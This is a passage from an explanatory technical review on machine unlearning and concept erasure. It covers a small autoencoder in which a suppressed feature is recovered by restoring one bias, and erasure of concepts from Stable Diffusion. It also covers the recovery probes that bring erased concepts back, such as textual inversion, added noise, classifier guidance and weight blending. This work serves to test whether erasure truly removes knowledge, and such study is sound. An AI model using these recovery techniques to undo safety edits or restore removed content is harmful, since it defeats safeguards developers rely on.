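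Under this arrangement, an edit that deletes B's direction from the hidden state also deletes A's. In 30 such models, the edit reduced detection of B to chance but raised the average squared error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0457. If the two directions were nearly but not exactly opposite, a linear edit could delete B and keep A, but only by amplifying some other direction. If the cosine between them were −0.9, the edit would have to amplify that other direction at least 2.3-fold.

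Samanta and colleagues then trained the network to stop reporting B. They first trained it to reconstruct all sixteen features and then ran 5,000 more steps to minimize

L = average of [(1/16) Σ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²]

The first term still rewards accurate reconstruction of every feature, including B, and the second penalizes any output for B. For a B of magnitude t, the output y that minimizes (y − t)²/16 + y² is t/17. To minimize the objective, the network therefore only has to shrink its output for B to a seventeenth of B's true size, which would leave an observer just as able to tell inputs with B from inputs without it.

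Training instead pushed B's output to exactly zero for almost every input. Once the value entering the ReLU is negative for all inputs, the gradient for that output is also zero, so the loss can't push the output back up. The result depended on both how training ran and what the loss rewarded, which is another reason not to infer an edit's mechanism from its objective.

### Restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen input with B gets a higher output for B than a randomly chosen input without it, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Like d′, AUROC measures sensitivity without depending on a particular threshold. After suppression, the average AUROC over 100 models with opposed A and B was 0.505.

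They then changed only the bias of B's output in each model, moving it linearly from its suppressed value to a value saved before suppression, and plotted the average output at each point. As the bias approached its saved value, the output for inputs with B rose and separated from the output for inputs without it. At the saved value, AUROC reached 0.815. With a threshold set on separate inputs to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, with an actual false-alarm rate of 1.09%.

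B's output could recover because suppression had raised its threshold but left a usable signal below it. When B is the only feature present, with magnitude m, the value entering the ReLU is q_B m + b_B, where b_B is the bias and the gain q_B is the product of B's encoder column and its row of decoder weights. After suppression, q_B was positive in all 100 models, so B still raised this value, but the bias kept the total below zero.

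In a separate set of 30 models, suppression lowered AUROC from 0.853 to 0.504, and most of this loss was due to the bias. Restoring only the bias raised AUROC to 0.820, whereas restoring only B's decoder weights raised it to 0.557. Restoring both recovered the original output exactly.

Changing a bias cannot reorder the inputs. If s is the score before the bias is added, then ReLU(s + b) exceeds a threshold τ ≥ 0 exactly when s exceeds τ − b. Any ranking that appears after restoring the bias was therefore already present in s. The output's AUROC had fallen to chance only because ReLU mapped different negative values of s + b to zero.

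This experiment is useful as a test of a recovery probe on an edit that is known to suppress B. The probe partly succeeded, lowering the average squared error on inputs containing B from 0.397 to 0.223, which is still above the 0.141 that the 30 separate models had before suppression. The experiment does not show that training tends to preserve hidden knowledge, because the fixed encoder preserved B's direction by construction.

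Even before the edit, no readout could have recovered B perfectly, because A and B point in opposite directions and the hidden state encodes only the difference between their magnitudes. For example, an input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same hidden state as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. A recovery probe should therefore be compared with the model's performance before the edit, not with perfect detection.

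### A larger output that is not a recovery

Samanta and colleagues also tried a change that raises B's output for the wrong reason. They replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so a score of −0.7 gives an output of 0.7 instead of zero. This makes the hidden scores visible but discards their sign.

Suppose the bias is −1, B raises the score by 0.3, and A lowers it by 0.3. Then B alone gives −0.7 and A alone gives −1.3. With the absolute value, the outputs are 0.7 for B and 1.3 for A, so the supposed detector of B responds more strongly to A. This happened in all 100 models, where the AUROC for telling B alone from A alone was zero. On ordinary mixtures of features, the AUROC was 0.159. Even an input with no features produced an average output of 0.766.

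| After suppression | AUROC | Error when B is present | Error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.0000 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.0014 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.9119 |

The two changes look about equally successful on inputs containing B, with errors of 0.223 and 0.229. Only the inputs without B show that one change restored detection and the other just made the output larger. Similarly, a recovery curve for an edited language model or image generator can rise because the probe makes the target more likely for every prompt.

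The absolute-value result is still evidence that the information remained. Its AUROC of 0.159 is far below chance, and reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.841. If the network had lost B entirely, the AUROC would be about 0.5 with or without the reversal. A probe that fails to recover a behaviour can therefore still show that the model retains something about the target, if the probe's errors are consistent.

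### When the encoder can also change

In a second experiment, Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train during suppression. The dose is the encoder's learning rate relative to the decoder's. The response is internal, so they measured it with a *linear probe*, a simple predictor that they trained separately to detect B from the hidden state.

| Encoder learning rate, relative to the decoder's | Length of B's encoder column | AUROC of the linear probe |
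|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.1623 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.511 |

At the highest rate, B's contribution to the hidden state was about a ninetieth of its original size. Restoring the saved bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 when the encoder was fixed. The same collapse occurred when A and B started perpendicular, so it did not depend on their sharing a line.

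As in the invented example, the outputs after suppression were too similar to tell the two internal states apart, but a further intervention separated them. Samanta and colleagues trained 30 more models that had learned their own encoders from the start. After suppression, the AUROC of B's output was 0.540 if the encoder stayed fixed and 0.546 if it could change. The errors on inputs containing B were 0.392 and 0.394. Restoring the bias then raised the AUROC to 0.658 in the models with the fixed encoder but lowered it slightly, to 0.519, in the others.

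Samanta and colleagues also trained boosted decision trees, which can pick up irregular patterns, on the same hidden states. The trees still detected B in the network with the trainable encoder, which seemed to have lost it in the earlier tests. Their AUROC was 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. When the experimenters added random noise equal to 10% of the hidden state's original typical size, the AUROC after suppression fell to 0.502, while the original network's was still 0.915. Suppression had left a very faint signal of B that a good enough predictor could find in the exact numbers, but a little noise covered it up.

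Whether to call this removal depends on who might try to recover the information. Someone with the weights can read the hidden state without noise and may have a better predictor than boosted trees. Research on concept erasure faces the same difficulty. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that linear erasure methods protect against linear predictors but not nonlinear ones. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed a gradual method meant to resist both. They plotted how much useful information the representation lost as the erasure progressed, which gives the second curve that a dose-response test needs.

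### Why training on other features weakened B

B's column shrinks mostly because of training on the other fifteen outputs, rather than the penalty on B's own output. Samanta and colleagues took 30 models in which they had suppressed B with a fixed encoder, then freed the encoder and continued training on different parts of the loss. When they trained only the other fifteen outputs, B's column shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0025, but it stayed at exactly 0.2000 if B was missing from every input. Training only B's own output left the column at 0.1756.

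B therefore faded because it interfered with the other features. Since B is independent of them, its movements of the hidden state disturb their reconstruction and never improve it. Samanta and colleagues derived the cost for a simplified case in which the rest of the network stays fixed. If v is B's encoder column, the error on the other fifteen features is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ_B²/16) vᵀHv

where the 16 comes from the training loss, σ_B² is the variance of B's magnitude, and the matrix H describes how strongly the other outputs react to a movement in each hidden direction. The extra error grows with the square of v, so training shrinks v. In this simplified case each component decays exponentially and never quite reaches zero, and a component that does not affect the other outputs does not shrink at all. That fits the faint signal that the decision trees found, though the real training also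 changed the decoder at the same time.

The retain term in many unlearning methods is training of this kind, and in this network such training caused most of the target's weakening. If something similar happens in larger models, the weight of the retain term could affect how much an edit removes, and a sweep that changed only the strength of the forgetting term would not reveal that effect.

### The last step of the network

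Much of the result with the fixed encoder came from ReLU, which turns all negative scores into zero. Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 30 models with GELU, a smooth function that behaves much like ReLU for large inputs but keeps small differences between negative inputs. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but hardly changed AUROC, which went from 0.853 to 0.851. Restoring the bias raised the output size to 0.039 and did not change the ranking.

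A dose-response curve of output size would have shown B almost disappearing from these models, while a curve of AUROC would have been nearly flat. In the ReLU models, both curves would have fallen. The fixed encoder preserved B's information equally in both cases, so the difference came from the last step, from score to output. Experimenters who can read a model's exact output values should therefore check whether small values still rank the cases correctly before using more invasive probes.

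Adding another layer produced the opposite problem, in which the bias probe failed on a network that had kept the information. In 30 models with a trainable ReLU layer between the fixed encoder and the output, suppression lowered AUROC from 0.787 to 0.509. Restoring the bias raised it only to 0.538, and restoring B's output weights as well brought it to 0.688. The first hidden state still carried B exactly as before because its encoder had not changed, but the middle layer no longer passed the information on in the same form. The probe's failure therefore could not establish removal.

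### From sixteen features to a language model

The network is small enough that B can be traced, but its size also makes it a weak guide to larger models. Samanta and colleagues knew which input was B and had a saved bias to restore. They did not test a real language model, and their one experiment on a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, is uninformative. Restoring a bias there raised the suppressed token's probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035, but raising a token's bias always raises its probability, and the experiment had no control with the target absent.

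Networks can learn an opposed pair of features on their own. When Samanta and colleagues let 1,200 networks learn their own encoders, A and B became nearly opposite in 5.4% of the runs where they occurred independently and in 48.3% of those where they never occurred together. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports nearly opposite pairs among frequently active features in two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The main result does not depend on such a pair. Across fifteen angles between A and B, from perpendicular to opposite, restoring the bias gave an average AUROC between 0.810 and 0.817.

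The assumption that features occur independently is harder to defend. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar autoencoders on the words that occur together in Wikipedia text. Related words came to share directions in a way that helped reconstruction. For example, "December" contributed to the output for "Christmas". If B helps predict the features a developer wants to keep, training on those features may preserve B instead of shrinking it. Knowledge in a language model is full of such connections, so the shrinking seen in the small network may be much weaker there, or absent.

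There is some evidence that training can suppress a behaviour in larger models by adding an opposing signal. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined a version of GPT-2 trained to avoid toxic text with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The training had added an offset, spread thinly over many weights, that moved activations away from the region that triggers toxic output. This is close to subtracting a constant in the invented unit. However, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) studied four language models and found that an earlier explanation, that DPO dampens a few toxic neurons, was incomplete. In a larger model, one edit may work in several ways at once, and a single gain and bias may not describe it.

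The small network also has no retrained reference, so Samanta and colleagues tested only whether a probe could recover information about B. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) analysed a different small network that does have one. Its training data contained a simple shortcut that predicted the label everywhere, and a more complex pattern that predicted the label in the retain set and the opposite label in the forget set. In the full data, the complex pattern's two effects cancelled out, so the network learned only the shortcut. A network trained without the forget set came to rely mainly on the complex pattern, even if the deleted data were a tiny fraction of the total.

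An edit can match the reference in this case only by teaching the network a feature it never had. Raising a threshold or lowering a gain can't do that. Dolgova and colleagues proved that unlearning by training on random labels never reached the reference's balance of features, even with further training on the retain set. Gradient ascent eventually reached it, but under some conditions it needed almost as much training time as starting from scratch.

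## Erasing a concept from an image generator at rising strength

Lu and colleagues made the clearest published attempt to infer an edit's mechanism by varying its strength. They worked with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. It is far too large for anyone to trace a concept through it the way Samanta and colleagues traced one feature through their small network. Lu and colleagues used several methods to erase thirteen concepts (ten kinds of object and three artists' styles). They drew strength curves for four of these methods and also tried to bring the concepts back in other ways, which gives an independent check on the curves.

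### How the prompt guides the picture

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having the network predict the noise. To make a new picture, the generator subtracts part of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. The early steps determine the layout and the later ones fill in detail (*Set You Straight*, 2025).

At each step the network makes two predictions for the unfinished picture x, one with the prompt c and one without it. The generator combines them:

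ε̃ = ε(x) + w[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance weight w multiplies it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture x given a prompt c is proportional to p(x)p(c|x), where p(x) is the picture's *unconditional likelihood*, or how probable it is without any prompt, and p(c|x) measures how well the prompt fits it. Guidance roughly favours pictures in proportion to p(x)p(c|x)ʷ, so raising w gives the prompt more influence.

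### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two models of erasure. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit changes how the prompt guides the picture but leaves p(x) largely unchanged. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit lowers p(x) for pictures that show the concept and leaves the guidance unchanged. In the abstract of the final paper, they write that destruction "potentially" removes the concept entirely, so "destruction" also covers edits that only make the concept rarer.

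Suppose that a generator without a prompt draws springer spaniels and other spaniels equally often, and that the prompt "English springer spaniel" fits springers ten times better than it fits other spaniels. With the prompt at guidance strength w, the odds of a springer are 10ʷ to 1. A destructive edit that makes springers 1,000 times rarer changes the odds to 10ʷ to 1,000, which is 1 to 100 at w = 1, even at w = 3, and 100 to 1 at w = 5. Stronger guidance therefore brings the springers back. An avoidance edit that makes the prompt fit all spaniels equally well leaves the odds even at every w.

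Taking logarithms shows how this relates to the invented unit with a gain and a bias:

log odds = log[p(springer)/p(other)] + w log[p(c|springer)/p(c|other)]

Destruction in this sense subtracts a constant from the first term, as suppression did for the invented unit. Avoidance shrinks the factor that multiplies w, as removal did. The names can therefore mislead. After avoidance, a prompt that names the concept may no longer produce it, but another input, such as a partial picture, still may. After destruction, a strong enough prompt may bring the concept back, unless its likelihood has fallen to zero.

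### The methods they compared

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, trains the network to respond to the concept's name with the prediction

ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where both predictions on the right come from the unedited model. The minus sign steers the picture away from whatever the name used to add. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the text enters the network, and ESD-u changes the network more widely.

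Unified Concept Editing (UCE) also changes the cross-attention layers, but it solves an equation for the new weights instead of training them. For example, it can make the name "Van Gogh" produce the internal signal that "art" produced before the edit (Bui, 2025, *Erasing Concepts*). Lu and colleagues tested UCE with an empty phrase as the replacement.

For gradient ascent, the forget set is 500 pictures of the concept. The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

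θ = θ₀ − α(θ_c − θ₀)

Here θ₀ are the original weights, θ_c are the copy's, and α is the strength of the edit, which Lu and colleagues set to 1.75. A sixth method, STEREO, looks for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

Lu and colleagues associate ESD and UCE with avoidance, and gradient ascent with destruction. They place task vectors nearer to destruction but say the division is not absolute, since task vectors and STEREO looked different under different tests.

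### Following the pictures as the edit grows

*Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier version of the work by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, describes the tracing test in most detail. They varied each edit's strength from 0% to 100%, prompted the model with the concept's name and generated 25 pictures per concept. They then ran the pictures through CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the content is similar.

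If e₁ to e₂₅ are the embeddings at strength s, their average, or centroid, is m(s). The response is the distance from the unedited model's centroid:

d(s) = ‖m(s) − m(0)‖

This response rises with the dose as the pictures move away from the original concept. A second curve showed the pictures' spread, their average distance from their own centroid.

The distance grew more linearly with edit strength for gradient ascent and task vectors than for ESD-x and ESD-u, where stronger edits added less and less. The images became more varied under ESD but stayed similar to one another under gradient ascent, even as they moved away from the original concept. Task vectors fell in between.

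Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model generates in place of the erased concept. ESD shifts the images towards what the model generates without a prompt, which could be almost anything. Gradient ascent shifts them to a nearby concept that is still likely under the model, which Lu and colleagues call a "memory sink". For example, after they erased English springer spaniels with gradient ascent, the model repeatedly generated one particular kind of dog.

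They also checked whether the original model could already draw these replacements. For three of the four concepts tested, it reproduced the replacement more consistently than the edited model did. The edit had therefore redirected the prompt to something the original model could already draw. This fits removal and suppression equally well. A model never trained on springers might well draw some other spaniel, but a UCE edit with "dog" as its replacement could have the same effect and leave the model's knowledge of springers intact.

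The later project page describes the shapes in different words, with gradient ascent and task vectors degrading the concept continuously while ESD produces "more abrupt transitions" and more varied pictures. The final paper emphasizes what the model generates in place of the erased concept, and its abstract presents the test as an analysis of these replacements.

A curve can be both sublinear and abrupt if the jump comes early, for example if 80% of the change happens in the first fifth of the dose range and the curve then flattens. But an abrupt change that comes late, as in the generators with blended weights, is not sublinear. A researcher who classified a new method by its abruptness could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who looked for flattening.

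### Bringing the concepts back

The table below shows the recovery probe results for six methods. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier's top prediction was the intended object. The last column covers prompts for concepts that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged.

| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | Completion | Added noise | Inpainting | Unrelated concepts |
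|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.7 | 52.2 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 69.1 | 75.0 |

All six edits looked successful when tested with a plain prompt. Textual inversion, which replaces the concept's name with a learned input, recovered most of what UCE and ESD-x had hidden but recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent. Of the four methods with strength curves, the two with straighter ones resisted this probe, while the two with flatter ones did not.

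This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A random division of the four methods into two pairs would match the probes one time in six. ESD-x and ESD-u also share a training objective, so they are hardly independent cases. Lu and colleagues proposed the two categories after seeing which methods resisted recovery, and then found the curves consistent with them, so the curves did not predict the probe results.

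In the completion test, the original model ran the first five of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. A partly formed picture cues the concept without its name, so it still works after an edit that only breaks the link between the name and the concept. The high scores for ESD and UCE are consistent with this kind of edit.

Lu and colleagues also ran this test with ten steps from the original model, so it covers more than one cue strength. The score rose from 42.7% to 62.1% for UCE and from 3.2% to 21.2% for STEREO, but only from 1.1% to 3.2% for gradient ascent. STEREO had looked almost as thorough as gradient ascent with the weaker cue, but the stronger cue revealed a much larger difference. The score must eventually rise for any edit, though, because after 50 steps the original model would have drawn the whole picture. To tell how much of the rise comes from retained knowledge,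 an experimenter would need to test how well a generator that had never learned the concept completes the same pictures.

Inpainting results are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues masked the centre of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill it in. They emphasize that task vectors still redrew recognizable concepts despite resisting textual inversion. But every method, including gradient ascent, scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, and even the unedited model reached only 77.7%. The mask covered about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier apparently judged the whole picture. The visible part may have been enough to identify a church or a garbage truck, regardless of what the model drew.

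Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well the filled-in area alone matched the concept's name, but the two versions of their work report conflicting results. The earlier paper gives scores of 23.9 for gradient ascent, 24.8 for task vectors and 25.9 for ESD-u, and uses the low scores of the first two methods to support the view that they destroy the concept. The later version gives 23.9 for ESD-u, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 25.9 for task vectors. One table presumably has the labels wrong. If the later one is right, ESD-u, which was supposed only to avoid the concept, was the worst of the three at redrawing it.

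### Noise and outside guidance

Adding random noise during denoising lets the image move away from the path that the edit favours. Lu and colleagues report that ESD and UCE models produced the target close to 0% of the time without added noise. The ordinary amount of noise raised this to 13.8% for ESD-u, 20.6% for ESD-x and 18.3% for UCE. Extra noise raised it further, to the figures in the table, though by less than four percentage points for UCE.

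The noise test also generated 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP scored as the best match. If a model produced the target in 1% of independent attempts, and the selection always found it, this procedure alone would give a success rate of 21%. Real attempts from one prompt are less independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Even so, ordinary sampling should get the same number of attempts before anyone attributes the success to the noise.

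Lu and colleagues support the noise test with a proof sketch. Random noise gives the path some chance of reaching any region of possible pictures, including regions that show the concept. If the path reaches one of those regions, the edited model may complete the concept if it retains a weak signal for it. The sketch assumes that this signal survives, which is the point in dispute. It also concludes only that the chance of drawing the concept is above zero, and that chance could be too small to notice.

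In another probe, Lu and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognize the concept in unfinished pictures and used it to steer the denoising. The concept then appeared in 45.6% of pictures for UCE, 47.8% for ESD-x and 30.2% for task vectors. The rate for task vectors was about five times their rate under textual inversion. Adding noise as well raised it to 35.1%. The rate for gradient ascent stayed near 4% in both tests.

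This is the best evidence that a straight strength curve does not guarantee removal. Task vectors had one of the straighter curves, and most other probes failed to recover the concept, yet it appeared in nearly a third of the pictures when the classifier, rather than the prompt, steered generation. The classifier was trained on pictures of the concept, so it may have supplied some of the information. The low score for gradient ascent shows that the classifier could not produce the concept alone, but gradient ascent had also damaged the generator more than task vectors had.

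Other groups have also found traces of erased concepts. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) examined nine erasure methods and six concepts, and found starting noise from which the edited models could still produce specific pictures of the erased concept. Such a search might succeed for any picture, so the paper also checked whether the noise was of a kind the generator would ordinarily draw, and it was. *M ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026) reports that learned inputs brought erased classes back more than half the time in many categories, across all the methods tested. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tests recovery by brief fine-tuning.

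### Why one curve is straight and another flattens

A simpler explanation for the shapes is that ESD moves the model's prediction towards a fixed target, while gradient ascent has no endpoint. Suppose each ESD step closes 2% of the remaining gap. After 20 of 200 steps the prediction has moved 33% of the way, after 100 steps 87%, and after 200 steps 98%. The curve flattens because little is left to change, whether or not the model still contains the concept.

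Task vectors have no such target. By construction, the weights move in a straight line, in exact proportion to α. Gradient ascent can also keep raising the model's error without limit. Lu and colleagues stopped it after 60 steps, or after ten for two of the concepts, because longer training easily breaks the model. A short range of doses can make a bent curve look straight. In the ESD example, stopping after 20 steps would have shown 18% of the change at ten steps and 33% at 20, which is close to a straight line.

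ESD can also produce a straight line if the experimenter varies η instead of the number of steps. Let g = ε(x, c) − ε(x) be what the prompt adds to the original model's prediction. Once training has reached its target, the prediction has changed from ε(x) + g to ε(x) − ηg. The size of this shift is (1 + η)g, which grows linearly with η, from 2g at η = 1 to 4g at η = 3. ESD works in the same way at each setting. Distances between finished pictures need not follow this linear pattern exactly, but a sweep of η could check whether they do.

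UCE offers a similar counterexample. If an experimenter applies only a fraction β of the change to the weights, the internal signal for "Van Gogh" becomes

(1 − β) × (old signal for "Van Gogh") + β × (old signal for "art")

assuming that the full edit replaces the signal exactly. The signal moves in a straight line as β grows, although the edit changes nothing beyond what the name calls up.

The strength axis makes the methods even harder to compare. If 100% is each method's final setting, 10% means six steps of gradient ascent for most concepts, one step for springer spaniels, 20 steps of ESD, or an α of 0.175. Papers also differ in what they use as ESD's full strength. For artists' styles, Gandikota (2023) trained ESD-x for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, whereas Lu and colleagues used 200 steps at twice that rate. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a crude measure of total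 training, and by that measure Gandikota's edit is 2.5 times as strong as theirs.

If the spread of the pictures is plotted against their distance from the original, stretching the dose axis cannot change the curve's shape, because each point combines two responses at the same dose. Gradient ascent and ESD would still differ on this plot, since the pictures stayed alike under gradient ascent and became more varied under ESD. However, this difference concerns what replaces the concept and doesn't show whether the concept remains in the model.

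### Averages that conceal sudden changes

A straight line for the centroid also does not show that each picture changed gradually. Suppose that at some strength a share q of the pictures has switched completely to a replacement, while the rest are unaffected. If the two groups have centroids m₁ and m₀, then

m(s) = (1 − q)m₀ + qm₁ and d(s) = q‖m₁ − m₀‖

If the share rises steadily with the dose, the curve is perfectly straight, even though every picture changes all at once.

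The spread of the embeddings helps to distinguish the two cases. Switching between groups adds q(1 − q)‖m₁ − m₀‖² to their variance, and this term is greatest when half the pictures have switched. Under gradient ascent the spread remained small throughout, which counts against switching unless the replacement lies very close to the original. The task-vector pictures did spread out, so some of them may have switched suddenly. Generating each picture from the same starting noise at every strength, and following it individually, would show whether it changes suddenly or gradually.

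The centroids of small samples also differ by chance. Two sets of 25 pictures from the same unedited model, made from different random noise, would typically have centroids separated by about 0.28 times the typical spread. An edit that made the pictures more varied without moving the true centroid would therefore increase the measured distance somewhat.

CLIP embeddings are also only one measure of what a picture shows. With a plain prompt, the later paper's CLIP scores for similarity to the erased concept were 24.3 for gradient ascent and 20.9 for ESD-u. By this measure, the pictures from gradient ascent resembled the concept more, although the classifier recognized it in even fewer of them. A picture of another breed of dog would have this effect, because CLIP would score it as similar to a springer but the classifier would not label it as one. Lu and colleagues warn that CLIP scores may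 not fully capture how far an edit has erased a concept.

### Damage and the use of prompts

The two methods that resisted recovery best also did the most harm to unrelated concepts. Accuracy on those concepts was 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO, compared with 71.3% for ESD-x. The erased concept may therefore have recovered less partly because the model's general ability to generate images had collapsed.

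Collapse probably does not explain all of gradient ascent's resistance to textual inversion. Gradient ascent's accuracy on unrelated concepts was 73% of ESD-x's. The same proportional loss would reduce ESD-x's 65.9% recovery rate under textual inversion to about 48%, far above the 0.6% Lu and colleagues measured for gradient ascent. This calculation assumes that damage affects ordinary prompts and recovery probes equally, which may be wrong. A direct check would be to run textual inversion on a concept the edit was not meant to affect. If textual inversion could recover churches but not springer spaniels from a model edited to forget springers, general damage could not be the reason.

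The methods also differ in how they use the concept's name. Lu and colleagues note that gradient ascent and task vectors depend on example pictures, whereas ESD trains the model's response to a particular prompt. The contrast is only partial, because they describe gradient ascent as using prompts alongside the training pictures. After an edit tied to one phrase, other phrases can still produce the concept, which could explain why textual inversion works so well against ESD. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by applying the same method with and without the concept's name and seeing whether the curve and the recovery rate change together.

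Varying the guidance weight w at each edit strength and recording how often the concept appears would test Lu and colleagues' two models more directly than the curve or the recovery probes. If the edit only lowers the concept's unconditional likelihood, raising w should bring the concept back, and stronger edits should need a higher w. If the edit has weakened the guidance, raising w should be less effective at restoring the concept, and after ESD it should push the picture further from the concept, because the concept's name now steers away from it. Very high values of w distort all pictures, so the experimenter would need to run the same sweep for an unrelated concept.

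## Blending the original weights with the edited weights

Lu and colleagues measured the strength of some edits in training steps and of others with a multiplier, which made their curves hard to compare. Blending the weights gives every weight edit the same kind of scale. The experimenter tests the blend θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁ at several values of t, where t = 0 gives the original weights and t = 1 gives the edited ones. At t = 0.3, every weight has moved 30% of the way to its edited value. This procedure, *linear interpolation*, needs no further training and works however the developer made the edit. For a task vector, it is equivalent to reducing the multiplier α, so t = 0.4 would reduce Lu and colleagues' multiplier of 1.75 to 0.7.

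The scale is still relative, because t is a share of one particular edit. Suppose an output disappears at t = 0.8. If the developer had moved the weights twice as far in the same direction, the output would have disappeared at t = 0.4. The position of the drop therefore depends partly on when the developer stopped editing. A developer who stops as soon as the output is gone will tend to find the drop close to t = 1.

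### Models that training never produced

The blends lie on a straight line between the original and edited weights. Training usually follows a curved path between them, because each step depends on the weights that the previous steps produced. The line and the path may meet only at their ends, so a response that changes at a lower t than another did not necessarily change earlier in training. To find out which changed first, the experimenter would have to save copies of the model during training and test them.

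A blend can also perform worse than both of the models it comes from. *Loss* is a model's prediction error, and *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which blends a model trained to follow instructions with one trained to reason, defines a *loss barrier* of height ε as a place on the line where

L(θ(t)) > max{L(θ₀), L(θ₁)} + ε

Two models have *linear mode connectivity* if no significant barrier lies between them. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this typically requires that the models share an early part of their training, or that someone first rearranges the units of one to match the other. An edited model starts from the original, so it meets the first condition, but a barrier is still possible. If there is one, general damage would lower the target response in the middle of the line, and a second curve for the retain set would reveal that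 damage.

Blending backwards from t = 1 does not work as a recovery probe either. If an erased concept returns at t = 0.7, that does not show that the edited model still had it, because the original weights make up 30% of the blend and may have supplied the concept.

### All or nothing in image generators

The clearest sudden drop is in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where detection fell from nearly 100% to 0%. Lee, Mai and colleagues worked mainly with a version of Stable Diffusion that draws 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. For many concepts, the pictures also looked unchanged until t reached the threshold. The researchers conclude that erasure is "all-or-nothing".

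They point out that this matters for developers who erase several concepts separately and then merge the resulting models. A plain average of two edited models applies each edit at half strength. If a concept disappears only once t reaches 0.7, it could return in the merged model, even though the edit had erased it completely before the merge.

Another of their findings suggests why the change might be sudden. Some methods that train the generator give the target's name a harmless replacement, much as UCE does, and call it an *anchor*. When Lee, Mai and colleagues erased different targets with the same anchor, the changes to the weights were highly correlated, so they depended more on the anchor than on the target. They suggest that the generator relearns the anchor's representation in place of the target's. A blend would then carry a mixture of the two signals, and the picture might switch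 when the anchor's signal became stronger than the target's. This would fit with Lu and colleagues, who associate abrupt transitions with avoidance. However, Lee, Mai and colleagues left recovery attacks to future work, and the drop could have a simpler cause.

### How a steady decline becomes a cliff

A classifier outputs a concept when its internal evidence for that concept exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero and the average evidence in a set of pictures falls steadily from 8 at t = 0 to −2 at t = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between pictures. The classifier then recognizes 98% of the pictures at t = 0.7, half at t = 0.8 and 2% at t = 0.9, so accuracy drops sharply even though the evidence falls steadily. A concept that started with evidence of 5 and fell at the same rate would disappear around t = 0.5. Neither the sharp drop nor its different position for different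 concepts therefore needs a special explanation.

Suppression and removal can even produce a cliff at the same place. For example, a signal might pass through two weights in succession, and a classifier might recognize the concept whenever the signal exceeds 4% of its original strength. If an edit removes the signal by reducing both weights to zero, the signal in the blend is (1 − t)², which falls to 4% at t = 0.8. If an edit keeps both weights and suppresses the signal by subtracting a constant, the signal is 1 − 1.2t, which also falls to 4% at t = 0.8.

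A stronger cue distinguishes the two edits, as it did for the invented unit with a gain and a bias. If the cue becomes 50% stronger at t = 1, the signal after the subtraction is 1.5 − 1.2, or 30% of its original strength, and the concept returns. If both weights are zero, no cue restores it. Plotting the signal before the classifier's mark would also distinguish the edits, since zeroing the weights gives a curve and the subtraction gives a straight line.

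A network's structure can also flatten part of a blending curve without any edit. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) examines straight lines between a network's random starting weights and its trained weights. Error can stay flat over much of such a line because the last layer's biases approach their final size sooner than the signal, which is scaled at every layer. In the paper's simplified model with r layers, multiplying all weights by t multiplies the signal by tʳ but the biases only by t. With four layers, the signal at t = 0.5 is about 6% of its final strength, while the biases have reached 50% and dominate the output. Networks trained without biases had a much shorter plateau or none. Lines between original and edited models start from a trained network, so this calculation does not directly apply, but a plateau there may also come from layers multiplying one another's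 effects.

### Counting whole answers

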